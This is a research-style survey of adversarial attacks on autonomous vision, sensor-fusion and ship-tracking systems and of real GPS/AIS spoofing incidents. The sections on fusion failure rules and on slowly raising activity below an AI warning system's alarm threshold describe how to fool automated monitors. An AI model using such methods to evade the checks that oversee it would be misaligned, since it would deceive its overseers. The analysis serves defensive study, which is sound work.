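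Walter and colleagues measured performance by loss, the average squared difference between the confidence score and the correct value, which is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one. A false contact with a score of 0.7 therefore has a squared difference of 0.49. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Attack | Loss with separate detectors | Loss with fusion | Reduction |
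|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.171 | 0.121 | 29% |
| Small changes across the image | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% |
| Patch in the camera image | 0.254 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One false AIS or radar signal | 0.513 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Three false signals | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% |
| Five false signals | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% |

In the paper's summary, Walter and colleagues claim reductions of "up to" 35 percent for altered images and "up to" 100 percent for patches and for spoofing. Spoofing reaches 100 percent only with a single false signal, which has nothing to support it, so the checks remove all confidence in it. With three or five false signals, some of the false AIS and radar contacts probably supported each other. Walter and colleagues write that the system improves as the number of false signals grows, but this is true only between three and five.

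Against altered images, JPEG compression did better than fusion, reducing the loss to 0.195. This older, simpler defence discards fine detail. Its results varied more from scene to scene, and Walter and colleagues argue that strong compression could also erase small, distant vessels, though they did not measure how often. Against patches, fusion clearly beat adversarial training, which reduced the loss only from 0.254 to 0.199.

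Fusion probably did worse against altered images because the sensors were not fully separate in that test. The detectors read the radar and AIS contacts from recorded images of the boat's displays, and the attack searched for changes that raised confidence in both at once. One altered image could therefore produce both a false radar contact and a false AIS contact.

All the attacks planted objects that did not exist. None tried to hide a real one, although that is how the poisoned model caused a collision. The test without an attack suggests that fusion may make some real objects harder to detect. Fusion improved the scores of real contacts on average, but the errors were more spread out, and their range implies that at least one real contact ended with a confidence below 0.23. The detectors normally need 0.3 to report anything. Fusion could similarly lower the score of a wooden fishing boat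 with no AIS and a weak radar echo.

The team ran demonstrations at sea, but the figures appear to come from attacks on images that the Bauza recorded between 2022 and 2024. They are therefore evidence about real sensor data, but not about whether an attacker could deliver the same changes across open water. Fusion also took 0.28 seconds per image instead of 0.10, which could matter on a small onboard computer.

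### Altering the record of a ship's voyage

An opponent who supplies the data needs no patch or access to a sensor. A ship's crew controls what its AIS transmitter reports, so a smuggler can misstate the ship's type. In *Testing Effects of Potential Adversary Manipulations of Ship-Tracking Data* (2024), Rowe, Lipow and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School examined how well machine learning recognises a ship's type when some of the data is false. They used one week of public AIS records from December 2021, covering 23,787 ships in American coastal waters.

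They combined these records into 15,590 tracks and described each by attributes such as average speed, length, number of straight stretches and average distance from the nearest port. Simple models learned to infer a ship's type from these attributes, since ferries, for example, repeat parallel routes while fishing boats wander within their grounds.

Rowe and colleagues then altered eight numerical attributes, usually one at a time. They moved a ship's value toward one end of the range in steps of a tenth of the distance, until it reached that end. Such summary figures are much easier to change in a spreadsheet than at sea. To lower its recorded average speed, a smuggler's ship would have to broadcast a consistent set of false positions for the entire voyage, or sail more slowly.

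The nine models listed in the paper reacted very differently. The random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the answer, fell only from 100 to 99.7 percent accuracy. Naive Bayes, which treats the attributes as independent clues, did about 70 percent worse when the researchers pushed values fully one way than fully the other. Decision tables resisted most changes but in extreme cases lost nearly 90 percent of their accuracy when the distance to port was false. Some changes made a model more accurate, and a second change often cancelled the effect of the first. Rowe and colleagues found no major vulnerabilities. They write that large enough changes defeated every model, but that anyone who inspected the data would notice such changes.

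The researchers tested the models on altered copies of the training data, so the random forest's result does not show how it would handle a false report from a ship it had never seen. A random forest can almost memorise its training examples. Its perfect score before any alteration probably comes from memorisation, because elsewhere in the paper accuracy at recognising ship types is 83 percent, or 94 percent when cargo ships and tankers count as one type.

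The project also aimed to expose manipulation by comparing models. Rowe (2023), in *Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence*, argues that data which fools one kind of model will rarely fool another, so frequent disagreement is a warning sign. The different reactions of the nine models make this plausible. But neither document reports how often disagreement revealed an alteration, or how often models disagreed about ships whose data had not been altered, so the method's value as an alarm is unknown. Attacks can transfer between neural networks, which is another reason for doubt, though Rowe's models differ from one another more than two neural networks do. And if a smuggler really sails like a fishing boat and reports the dimensions of one, all nine models may agree on the wrong answer because they all rely on the same source of data.

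### What fusion costs the attacker, and when it fails

Separate sensors are a better defence than separate models because the attacker has to deceive each sensor in a different way. A printed pattern has no effect on radar, and a false AIS message does not appear on camera. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the sensors' readings. Suppose an attacker has an independent 30 percent chance of fooling each of three sensors, whether to plant a false object or to hide a real one.

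| The system accepts an object if | Chance of planting a false object | Chance of hiding a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor reports it | 66% | 3% |
| At least two report it | 22% | 22% |
| All three report it | 3% | 66% |

A strict rule makes it hard to plant a false object but easy to hide a real one, because defeating one sensor is enough to hide it. A lenient rule does the opposite. An attacker who knows the rule can choose the easier aim. The drone's owners might learn the rule by probing the boat. If the boat gives way to vessels that broadcast AIS and ignores similar ones that do not, it probably needs AIS to confirm what its other sensors report.

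Walter and colleagues met a version of this problem in their tests. Their first, basic fusion system accepted a false AIS ship if a small real object, such as a buoy, was in the right place for the radar and camera to detect, so they added the size check. An attacker who knew about the check would need an object as large as the ship it imitated, which they think would cost more than it was worth. They also assume that false radar echoes are hard to produce. An attacker might instead disable some of the sensors, and Walter and colleagues warned in their earlier study that this could leave a system dependent on the one sensor the attacker can fool.

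Sensors can also fail together without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues describe the Uber test car, equipped with a camera, radar and lidar, that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, and the software reclassified her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the collision. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues use the case to warn against majority voting, since two of the three sensors failed to identify her correctly. But the car apparently did not use voting, and instead used individual sensors' reports as they came in. The case is stronger evidence for keeping an object's history when its label changes. According to the accident investigators, a later version of the software that kept this history would have avoided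 the collision.

The calculation in the table also fails if the sensors share a source. If one false signal reaches all three, the attacker has to succeed only once, and the chance of success is 30 percent under every rule. Satellite navigation is such a source for many ships. Bhatti and Humphreys (2017) showed that false GPS signals could steer a vessel off course, and that modern ships depend crucially on satellite navigation even when they carry many other good instruments. The positions shown on the electronic chart and broadcast over AIS commonly come from the same receiver, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct.

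Radar can expose a ship's false position near a coast, where the radar picture no longer matches the chart, but in open water there may be nothing to compare. Some false positions are obvious without radar. Georgia Tech (2026) mapped ships that appeared to sail in perfect circles in the Black Sea in January 2025. A careful attacker would move the position slowly, and Bhatti and Humphreys found that the crew could then mistake the deception for an ocean current. They propose a detector that compares each new position with the one the ship should have reached, but a slow deception keeps the difference small, and real currents constantly produce small differences too.

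## Evidence from wars and military programmes

In the war in Ukraine, tens of thousands of partly autonomous weapons have faced opponents with strong reasons to deceive them. Evidence about attempts to deceive them comes from satellite pictures, press interviews, soldiers and companies with products to sell. Each case raises three questions: did anyone use a countermeasure, did they aim it at an algorithm, and did it work? An answer is "documented" if photographs, official papers or several independent reports support it, "claimed" if it depends on one interested party, and "inferred" if someone has worked it out from timing or appearance.

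### How much the drones decide for themselves

Jamming is one reason Ukraine put AI on its drones. A small attack drone normally depends on a pilot who watches its video, and it is usually lost if the enemy jams the radio link. Wilson and Donnelly, in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, describe kits that let a drone finish its flight without the pilot. One maker accounts for 33,000 of them. The pilot flies towards the target and draws a box around it on the screen. Software on the drone then follows the object in the box until impact, without the radio link or GPS. Jamming doesn't stop the drone during this final stage, so the defender has to shoot it down or confuse its software.

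An adversary has almost no policy to learn from such a drone, because a person has already chosen the target and the software only has to keep it in view. The American-made Hornet, which Ukraine has used since spring 2026 against supply lorries up to 200 kilometres behind the front, does more. According to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, the Hornet's AI may flag possible targets, and the drone attacks the one its operator selects. Some experts think it can also find and strike targets on its own, but a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, says a human always authorises the strike.

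Manufacturers and governments have reasons to exaggerate what their software can do. The Russian company Kalashnikov says that visual identification allows its KUB attack drone to cover up to 60 times more ground in a flight. Wilson and Donnelly doubt this, because the drone's technical documents suggest that it uses satellite guidance and simply locks on to contrast in the picture. Fooling such a drone would provide little evidence about learned models. Lenta.ru's *Влияние дронов с ИИ на маскировку в зоне СВО оценили* (2026) repeats a Russian Telegram channel's claim that AI drones can find vehicles under trees. On the Ukrainian side, UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* advertises detection of Russian equipment in 2.2 seconds, but that figure doesn't measure how often the software is wrong or how easily a decoy fools it.

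### Tyres on Russian bombers

A satellite picture from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber at Russia's Engels-2 air base with car tyres laid across its wings and fuselage. Other pictures show tyres on Tu-160 bombers and a Su-34 fighter-bomber. In October 2024, DroneXL (2024) relayed a report of up to 20 tyres on each wing of bombers at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle.

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* infers the tyres' purpose partly from the timing. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow missiles and was beginning to use a land-attack version of its Neptune missile, reportedly with a similar infrared seeker. Near the end of the missile's flight, such a seeker compares its infrared image with a stored library of targets. Jamming has no effect on the seeker because it does not depend on radio signals, but tyres might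 change a bomber's appearance enough to prevent a match. Other observers thought the tyres might offer some physical protection against drones.

The article's headline says that the US military "confirms" the first explanation. Its evidence is a September 2024 remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". This supports the idea that tyres can confuse such models, but it is not evidence of why Russian commanders ordered them. The first explanation is therefore still an inference, though a reasonable one. The article also gives no example of a missile or drone that missed because of the tyres.

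The missiles may have compared pictures with a stored library by fixed rules rather than with a learned model. If so, the tyres were a countermeasure to an older kind of automation.

Moore mentioned the tyres to argue that troops who notice such a change should be able to label new pictures and update the model themselves. If the update takes six months, she said, the opponent can put something else on the wings the next day and defeat the model again.

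Russia has tried other visual tricks. Crews painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, and a submarine silhouette with a false sail (the tower on top of the hull) appeared at a naval base. The War Zone inferred that these were meant to draw missiles away from real targets. In an earlier article, it also inferred that new paint on Black Sea warships was meant to disrupt the Storm Shadow missile's image matching by breaking up the ships' outlines. Photographs document the ships' paint but not its purpose.

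### Striped lorries

In June 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military lorries painted in black and white stripes. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian report that draws on The Telegraph, says Ukraine's attacks on supply routes quadrupled between February and May. It also says that developers trained the Hornet on thousands of hours of video of Russian military equipment.

Two specialists told RFE/RL that the stripes might work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy said that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with a label. If its training pictures showed green lorries, often marked with the letter Z, a striped lorry lacks some of the features it relies on. Todd Humphreys, who worked with Bhatti on steering ships by false GPS signals, said the paint makes the lorries "out of distribution", or unlike the training pictures. He expects any benefit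 to be brief, because Ukraine can retrain the model on thousands of pictures of painted lorries. Russia could then change the pattern. A lorry with black and white swirls has already appeared, though it may or may not be a response to retraining.

Whoever chose the stripes only needed to guess that the Hornet's model was trained on pictures of ordinary Russian lorries, and did not need to study its decisions. If the stripes work, they are evidence that simple attacks on perception can succeed in war, but not that either side has worked out how the other's autonomous systems make decisions.

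Ukrainian analysts are sceptical of the zebra camouflage. In УНИАН's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны*, they object that the similar "dazzle" paint of the First World War was designed to mislead optical rangefinders aimed at large, distant ships. This weakens the historical comparison, but paint can confuse a detector for other reasons. Defence Express, a Ukrainian publication quoted by Vesti.bg, makes the stronger objection that a human operator still chooses the target and may not even notice the stripes through a thermal camera.

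How much the operator helps depends on when he sees the lorry. If he watches one drone's video throughout the flight, stripes may make the lorry easier for him to spot. But if software searches video from several drones and alerts him only when it finds something, he may never see a lorry that the software misses. This second arrangement is at least plausible, because RFE/RL reports that the Hornet could allow one operator to oversee several drones. Brave1 says Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but it would not discuss specifics.

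Adapting the detector could also put civilians at risk, because military and civilian vehicles share these roads. De Cubber warns that a model trained to find military buses must not start flagging school buses. Loosening the model so that it detects vehicles in unfamiliar paint could make such errors more likely.

### Decoys and provocations

Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed decoys into Ukraine alongside its armed drones. The foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar so well that a small drone looks like an armed one. War on the Rocks cites media reports that decoys made up half of some swarms. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine has responded with cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting. The decoys clearly make air defence more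 expensive, but they do this by deceiving radar, which works the same way whether a soldier or a program reads the result.

Decoys are less economical on the ground. An inflatable armoured vehicle costs at least $10,000 and the cheapest attack drones about $400, so the decoy would have to use up 25 of them to pay for itself in munitions alone. It could still be worthwhile if it protected a real vehicle or drew attention away from an advance.

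The same article suggests that a new decoy might fool an automated classifier until the classifier's owners collect examples of the decoy and retrain it. The author expects the advantage to be brief, and he calls the idea a hypothesis because outsiders cannot see classifiers' decisions. He founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but he separates the hypothesis from what he saw at the front.

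He saw the response to the fake radio call at Pokrovsk. The Ukrainians learned from that response that Russian forces held the trench and apparently had a prisoner there, but they did not learn a new decision rule. They already expected soldiers to go and look if they heard an enemy claim to be in their trench, and they used this expectation to find out who was there. The drone's owners, by contrast, know much about each encounter but don't know the boat's decision rule.

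He also describes Operation Vivaldi, in which Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook the settlement of Nove in September 2026. Its commander called deception a key factor, and a special unit used fake signatures to create a false picture of the battlefield. But the corps also attacked Russian drone crews, kept the operation secret and used jamming, which its deputy commander said helped disrupt about 20,000 drones. An outsider cannot separate the effect of the deception from that of the other measures, or tell whether it misled any software.

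Wilson and Donnelly write that adversaries now place adversarial patches on or near military equipment, but they name no incident. This claim needs more support because the printed patches in the RAND test stopped working above about 100 feet.

| Case | Was it used? | Was it aimed at automated recognition? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres on bombers | Documented | Inferred | Unknown |
| Outlines on tarmac and warship paint | Documented | Inferred | Unknown |
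| Striped lorries | Documented | Inferred | Disputed |
| Gerbera and Parodiya decoys | Documented | Aimed at radar and air defences generally | Costs to the defender documented |
| Fake radio call | Claimed by a participant | No, aimed at soldiers | Claimed by a participant |
| Operation Vivaldi | Claimed by the corps | Unclear | Success claimed, share due to deception unknown |
| Adversarial patches in war | Claimed without an incident | Yes, if used | Unknown |

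### American programmes

Official documents show that the US military wants to counter autonomous systems, but they reveal little about whether it can. In 2016, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, urged the Pentagon in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* to prepare to counter adversaries' use of autonomy. The board's *Counter Autonomy* (2020) defines its subject as anything that could make an autonomous system fail in its mission, including destroying the system, poisoning its data, and causing its operator to lose trust in it.

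The task force reported in 2020 that it had "struggled to find programs" on the subject anywhere in the US government, apart from the many that dealt with drones. It recommended dedicated attack teams and a training force that would imitate an adversary's autonomous systems. Troops could rehearse against this force repeatedly without alerting the real opponent. But if it behaved differently from that opponent, they might learn to exploit weaknesses that exist only in the imitation.

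Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme of the Pentagon research agency DARPA, worked on defending AI models against attacks. According to NDTV, its researchers released software for testing models against attacks and a set of images for studying how physical patches affect object detectors. They also gave some tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. These products help developers find weaknesses in their own models, mostly by altering the models' inputs.

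In April 2024, the U.S. Navy's *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Autonomous Counter-Countermeasures* asked small companies for methods to identify strategies against opponents' autonomous systems and to protect the Navy's own systems from similar strategies. It notes that existing work usually examines altered inputs and neglects the rest of the autonomous system. In the first phase, companies would study autonomy in air combat and list the points at which an opponent could attack it. In the second, they would build prototype software to find serious vulnerabilities in scenarios that the government supplied.

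The Navy's reading list includes a 2022 paper by Bookman and colleagues, *Autonomous system identification and exploitation through observation of behavior*, whose title could also describe the drone owners' plan. It also includes a paper on radar countermeasures that Krishnamurthy co-wrote, so the Navy knew of research on strategic interaction with adaptive radars. The list shows official interest in learning from behaviour, but an invitation to do research doesn't show that the research succeeded.

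Aptima (2025), an American contractor, announced a Navy project called STAR that appears to answer this request, since the announcement repeats much of its wording. Aptima's *STAR-I* carries the headline "Developing Methods to Counter Opponent Autonomous Systems", but the announcement mainly describes protecting the Navy's own aircraft. STAR uses three agents built on language models:

- one collects information about known attacks, defences and naval systems;
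- one writes test scenarios, with steps and code templates for attacking or defending a particular system;
- one turns the test results into a report for the user.

The announcement describes a plan and gives no results. The scenarios could presumably also help an attacker who had a good enough model of the opponent's aircraft. STAR's agents would not supply that model by themselves, so the Navy would still have to get it from intelligence, captured equipment or observation.

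Another research topic, listed on the contracting site HigherGov, is AI that devises electronic attacks in near real time, including against unfamiliar sensor signals. To attack an unfamiliar sensor, such a system would have to learn something about it during the encounter. This document also describes a goal rather than a result.

### Australian proposals and Chinese writing

In an October 2020 article for The Forge, Jacob Simpson proposed that Australia attack the AI an opponent uses to warn of an approaching operation. If this AI treats a sudden rise in military transport flights as a sign of attack, Australia could keep its flights below the level that triggers a warning, or increase them slowly so that the AI learns to treat the higher level as normal.

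An invented example shows how the slower method works. An AI compares each day's flights with the average of the previous ten days and raises an alarm if the difference is nine or more. A jump from 20 flights to 40 sets off the alarm at once. If flights instead increase by one a day, each day's count is at most 5.5 above the average, so the count reaches 40 after 20 days without an alarm. A second rule that compared flights with the same month last year would probably catch the gradual rise.

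The attacker needs to know which activities the AI counts and roughly where its thresholds lie. Watching the enemy may not reveal this, because an alarm inside its headquarters need not produce a visible response. Simpson suggests testing the tactics on a simulated copy of the AI, if Australia can learn enough about how the enemy built the original.

His central aim is to make the opponent distrust its own system. He argues that one successful deception might permanently damage that trust, but gives no example. Commanders might instead blame the particular model, retrain it and keep using it.

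The other Forge essay, on breaking an adversary's AI, proposes two concepts, "Data Deserts" and "Inverse Logic", to exploit AI's dependence on data and predictability. It argues that Australia cannot match the spending of larger powers, but overstates the gap by putting American AI spending in 2022 at about $875 billion. The essay's own table gives a smaller figure for the entire US defence budget, and puts pledged annual military research spending on AI at between $0.8 billion and $2.5 billion. Both articles are proposals by individual writers, and The Forge says the views it publishes are not necessarily those of the Australian government.

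Chinese military writers are also interested in contests between algorithms. Some recommend testing enemy algorithms and then disrupting them, according to a summary in Defense One, but their advice is not evidence that Chinese forces have tried this or that it works.

### Why there is so little evidence

Some of the most relevant material is secret. The Defense Science Board withheld its intelligence recommendation on counter-autonomy as sensitive. It published the executive summary, but according to its website, readers must contact the board for the full report. The second phase of the Navy's research may also be classified. The absence of public successes is therefore weak evidence that no one has succeeded, though the secrecy does not show that anyone has.

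The side that uses a countermeasure rarely has access to the system it hopes to fool. A Russian commander can count the striped lorries that return, but does not know whether a drone overlooked them, saw them and chose different targets, or never flew near them. Ukrainian developers may have recordings that show which of these happened, but publishing them would show Russia which patterns work.

Public investigations into civilian accidents are much more informative than military disclosures. In the Uber case, investigators established how the software had reclassified the pedestrian in the last seconds before the collision. Armed forces have good reason not to publish a similar account of a failed weapon while the enemy could still exploit the fault.

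Even a complete recording may not reveal why one attack failed. Suppose a detector normally misses 20 of every 100 plain lorries and 30 of every 100 striped ones. The stripes then account for only 10 of the 30 misses, and an investigator cannot tell which 10. Weather, distance or an awkward angle could explain any one of them.

The investigator would need to compare many similar encounters. A standard statistical estimate of the number of lorries needed in each group is

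*n* ≈ 7.84 × [0.2(1 − 0.2) + 0.3(1 − 0.3)] / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290.

The number 7.84 assumes a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The investigator would therefore need about 290 plain lorries and 290 striped ones, seen under similar conditions. Tochnyi, an open-source monitoring group cited by Vesti.bg, located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. That count cannot show whether stripes make a difference, because it leaves out the lorries that drones missed and covers the month before the pictures of stripes appeared.

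### What would show that one side had learned the other's policy

A convincing case would need much more than a picture of a strange object on a wing. For the patrol boat, it would include:

1. A dated record of the drone's approaches and the boat's responses.
2. A prediction, written before the operation, of what the boat would do in a new situation.
3. The boat's own logs, showing that it perceived the situation correctly and that its policy chose the predicted action.
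4. Records of similar encounters in which nobody tried to exploit the habit, to show how often the boat does the same thing anyway.

The comparison matters because some predictions are easy. If the boat leaves its post in four out of five ordinary encounters, and the encounters are independent, a prediction that it will leave six times in a row would be correct about 26 percent of the time. If it leaves in only one out of five, the same prediction would be correct by chance about once in 15,600 attempts, so success would be strong evidence that the drone's owners knew something useful about the boat.

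They might still have learned it from a spy or a stolen copy of the software. The dated record would help rule this out if it showed their predictions improving as they made more approaches. The evidence would be stronger if the predictions stopped working after the boat's makers changed its policy, while its sensors and orders stayed the same.

The boat's logs would also show whether the attack was on its perception or its policy. If the boat had mistaken the drone for a missile, the drone's owners might have exploited poor recognition without learning how the boat chooses its course. If it had correctly identified a small drone and turned west anyway, the weakness would lie in the policy.

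## Recorded interference with civilian navigation and tracking signals

Ferries, tankers and fishing boats also use the strait that the boat guards, and airliners fly over it. Their crews depend on some of the same signals and data as the boat and the drone, although they take no part in the contest.

Suppose the patrol drone navigates by GPS and the boat's owners jam GPS to keep it away. A passing ferry also loses its position, because a jammer affects every receiver in range. If the owners instead spoof GPS to lead the drone off course, the ferry's chart shows the wrong position.

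Civilian data also becomes a target if the boat's software uses AIS reports to decide which radar contacts are merchant ships. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, China can use its growing fleet of civilian vessels to help watch the ocean and supply observations to learned classifiers. The article recommends disguising American warships with paint and added structures so that the classifiers misidentify them. A disguise that worked might also cause errors in the camera software on a nearby civilian vessel.

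Probing could leave false traces in public records. The drone's owners might make a nonexistent ship appear on AIS to see whether the boat moves to meet it. Other vessels in the strait would also see it on their screens, and tracking websites would store its voyage. Years later, somebody might train a model on those records without knowing the voyage was invented.

People who use these networks also react to false data, and their reactions can make the public tracking data worse. A captain who fears an attack switches off the ship's transmitter. A tracking company deletes reports that look wrong, or holds them back until an analyst checks them. Both precautions are sensible, but they leave other ships with less information.

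### Why the signals are easy to disturb

A GNSS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very faint. Jacobs's *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz* compares them to the light of a 20-watt bulb spread over the whole Earth. Signal strength falls with the square of the distance, and GPS satellites orbit at about 20,000 kilometres, so a signal sent with the same power from 20 kilometres away arrives (20,000 / 20)² = 1,000,000 times stronger. Most civilian GNSS signals also carry no proof of origin, so an ordinary receiver cannot verify that a signal came from a satellite.

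AIS and ADS-B are also weak because they rely on ships and aircraft to report their own positions. These reports may be wrong, either because someone falsified them or because the receivers on board have picked up false satellite signals. An impostor can also send messages in another ship's name, because AIS has no built-in way to verify the sender. ADS-B messages carry no signature either. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Under the Radar* reports that more than 400,000 AIS devices are in operation, all using unprotected radio channels.

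Someone can also insert invented reports into a tracking website's data without transmitting anything by radio. All of these causes, as well as accidents, can produce the same false position on a map. *GNSS RFI*, a Boeing presentation (Murphy, 2026), lists faulty transmitters and rare atmospheric events among the unintentional causes of interference with satellite signals.

### Warships that were somewhere else

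On 17 September 2020, tracking data showed the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth heading for the Irish Sea with five escorts, but satellite pictures of the same places showed empty water. The case comes from *Phantom Warships Are Courting Chaos in Conflict Zones* (2021), a Wired report reproduced by the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for backups to GPS. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst working with the non-profit groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, found that more than 100 warships from at least 14 European countries, Russia and the United States appeared to have false tracks dating from August 2020 onwards. Some tracks approached foreign naval bases or entered disputed waters.

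In June 2021, the website MarineTraffic showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate approaching Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Bateman reports in *HMS Defender* (2021) that a live webcam showed both ships in port at Odessa, about 300 kilometres away. Days later the Defender did sail past Crimea, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots.

The false tracks came only through shore-based receivers, according to Engadget's *Over 100 warship locations have been faked in one year*, whereas satellites would normally pick up a real ship's broadcasts as well. RNTF's editor thought nobody had transmitted them by radio. If so, officers on ships near the false positions would have seen nothing unusual on their own AIS screens. The tracks would have deceived only people and programs that relied on the collected data.

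Nobody has established who made the tracks or why. Todd Humphreys first suspected Russia, but then found false tracks of Russian ships too, as he explained in Iowa Public Radio's *More Than 100 Falsified Ship Locations Cause Confusion At Sea* (2021). A Danish naval analyst told Bateman that the Defender track was probably a warning to the British and Dutch crews. The Irregular Warfare Initiative considers Russian sponsorship likely, but the false tracks of Russian ships are a reason for caution.

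This case looks more like probing than any other public case. Somebody faked warship tracks where they might alarm an opponent, and could then have watched for a response. However, there is no public evidence that anyone recorded responses or that a learned model was processing the data. Most warships switch off AIS on active duty, so the Russian navy also had little reason to believe the tracks.

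### Tankers with invented voyages

The purpose is much clearer when oil tankers misreport their positions. In February 2023, four tankers broadcast elaborate false tracks in the western Black Sea while they were hundreds of miles away, according to Global Fishing Watch, which links such tracks to evasion of sanctions on Russian oil. That year, more than 50 tankers appeared to be sailing around southern Africa and up its west coast, but the tracking company Spire Maritime found that they were entering Venezuelan waters, probably to load oil in breach of sanctions.

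Satellite pictures often expose ships that broadcast false positions. The Conversation's *We tracked a North Korean dark ship* compares the journey the tanker New Konk broadcast in 2023 with pictures of its real one. That July, a satellite photographed it transferring oil to another ship, which delivered the oil to North Korea. Scientific American describes another tanker, later seized, that reported a position off Guyana while a satellite picture showed it near Venezuela.

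Some of these crews may be misleading machine-learning models. The Irregular Warfare Initiative reports that companies such as Windward and HawkEye 360 use AI to search AIS records for odd behaviour, including long stops in mid-ocean and sudden disappearances. It also reports that smugglers increasingly invent voyages instead of switching off their transmitters, because a gap in the record attracts attention. If an invented voyage looks ordinary, a model trained to detect unusual behaviour might well miss it.

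But the same false voyage also deceives insurers, port officials and police officers who look at the map themselves. A smuggler only has to know what a normal voyage looks like, not how a particular model makes decisions. There is no public evidence that any of these crews tested their false tracks against a model first.

### Counting interference at sea and in the air

Because anyone can collect AIS broadcasts, researchers can use them to look for spoofing. If two reports from one ship are 10 minutes and 300 kilometres apart, the ship would have had to travel at 1,800 kilometres an hour. A single jump like this may come from a faulty device. If dozens of unrelated ships jump to the same place at the same time, a false signal that reached all of them is a better explanation.

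Researchers at Georgia Tech searched data from more than 367,000 vessels for such impossible movements and grouped the movements into persistent hotspots. Their paper, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026), presents this as the first global measurement of large-scale GPS spoofing at sea. They found persistent anomalies in 31 areas and strong evidence of wide-area spoofing in at least 22 of them, according to RNTF's summary, *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026). A search for abnormal movement will probably miss the slow deceptions that Bhatti and Humphreys described.

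*SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) describes a similar tool, which found recurrent patterns in several regions, including the Baltic Sea around Kaliningrad. But the tool also flagged events near Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may have been faults in the data. Its developers warn that AIS data alone cannot establish who caused an event.

Airlines' reports of jamming rose by 67 percent between 2023 and 2025, and their reports of GPS spoofing rose by 193 percent, according to the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026). Part of the rise may reflect better reporting, since pilots now know more about the problem.

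IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) lists three main dangers: flying a working aircraft into the ground, mid-air collisions and runway accidents. Overall accident figures so far show no matching rise. Airlines had 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, down from 1.42 in 2024, although the five-year average was slightly lower, at 1.27. With only 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, a small added risk could easily go unnoticed, and the figures exclude near misses.

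On 25 March 2025, the UN agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications jointly expressed "grave concern" about the growth of jamming and spoofing, and called on governments to urgently protect satellite navigation frequencies (ICAO, *Aviation, maritime and telecoms agencies raise alarm over increase in jamming*, 2025). Interference can affect flights far outside the area where it occurs, for instance if an aircraft's navigation equipment does not recover after the aircraft leaves that area. The telecommunications agency, ITU (2025), says that people often jam signals to avoid being tracked or for security and defence. Four days before the announcement, ITU's Radio Regulations Board had urged particular governments to comply with the agency's constitution.

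### Two shipping accidents in 2025

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea, near Jeddah, on 10 May 2025. The day before, UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a British office that exchanges warnings with merchant ships, had received several reports of GPS interference in the area. The tracking company Pole Star Global compared a satellite picture of the ship with its AIS reports. According to gCaptain, the comparison showed that the ship had stayed in one area while some of its reports placed it further south, probably because of interference.

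The Maritime Executive (2025) described GPS jamming as speculation three days after the accident. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reported that several independent analyses had identified deliberate interference as the likely cause, though the ship's owner had not confirmed it. The false AIS positions are good evidence that the ship's equipment received bad signals, but they do not show that the officers steered by them. To establish that, investigators would need the ship's recordings of the position on the electronic chart, the radar picture and the orders to the helm.

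The purpose of the Red Sea interference is also unconfirmed. It may have been military jamming against drones and missiles, because the area had seen repeated attacks on shipping, but nobody has publicly linked the signals that reached the Antonia to a particular operation.

On 17 June 2025, during fighting between Israel and Iran, the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided near the Strait of Hormuz and caught fire. The evidence that interference contributed is weaker here. Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* reports sustained interference with the ship's navigation earlier the same day and calls it a growing threat to shipping. Windward sells maritime intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in such threats. Lloyd's List dates some interference with the Front Eagle's AIS to 15 June, more than 24 hours before the collision.

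The energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. This finding was preliminary, and the ministry did not link the collision to interference, according to MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025). The Front Eagle's operator called the collision a navigational incident unrelated to the conflict, though it too had an interest in how the accident was explained. UKMTO saw no sign of hostile activity, according to Shipping Australia (2025). That is evidence against an attack on the ships, but a wrong AIS position can also cause a crew to misjudge another ship's course. The public evidence does not show whether this happened.

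### The Gulf in 2026

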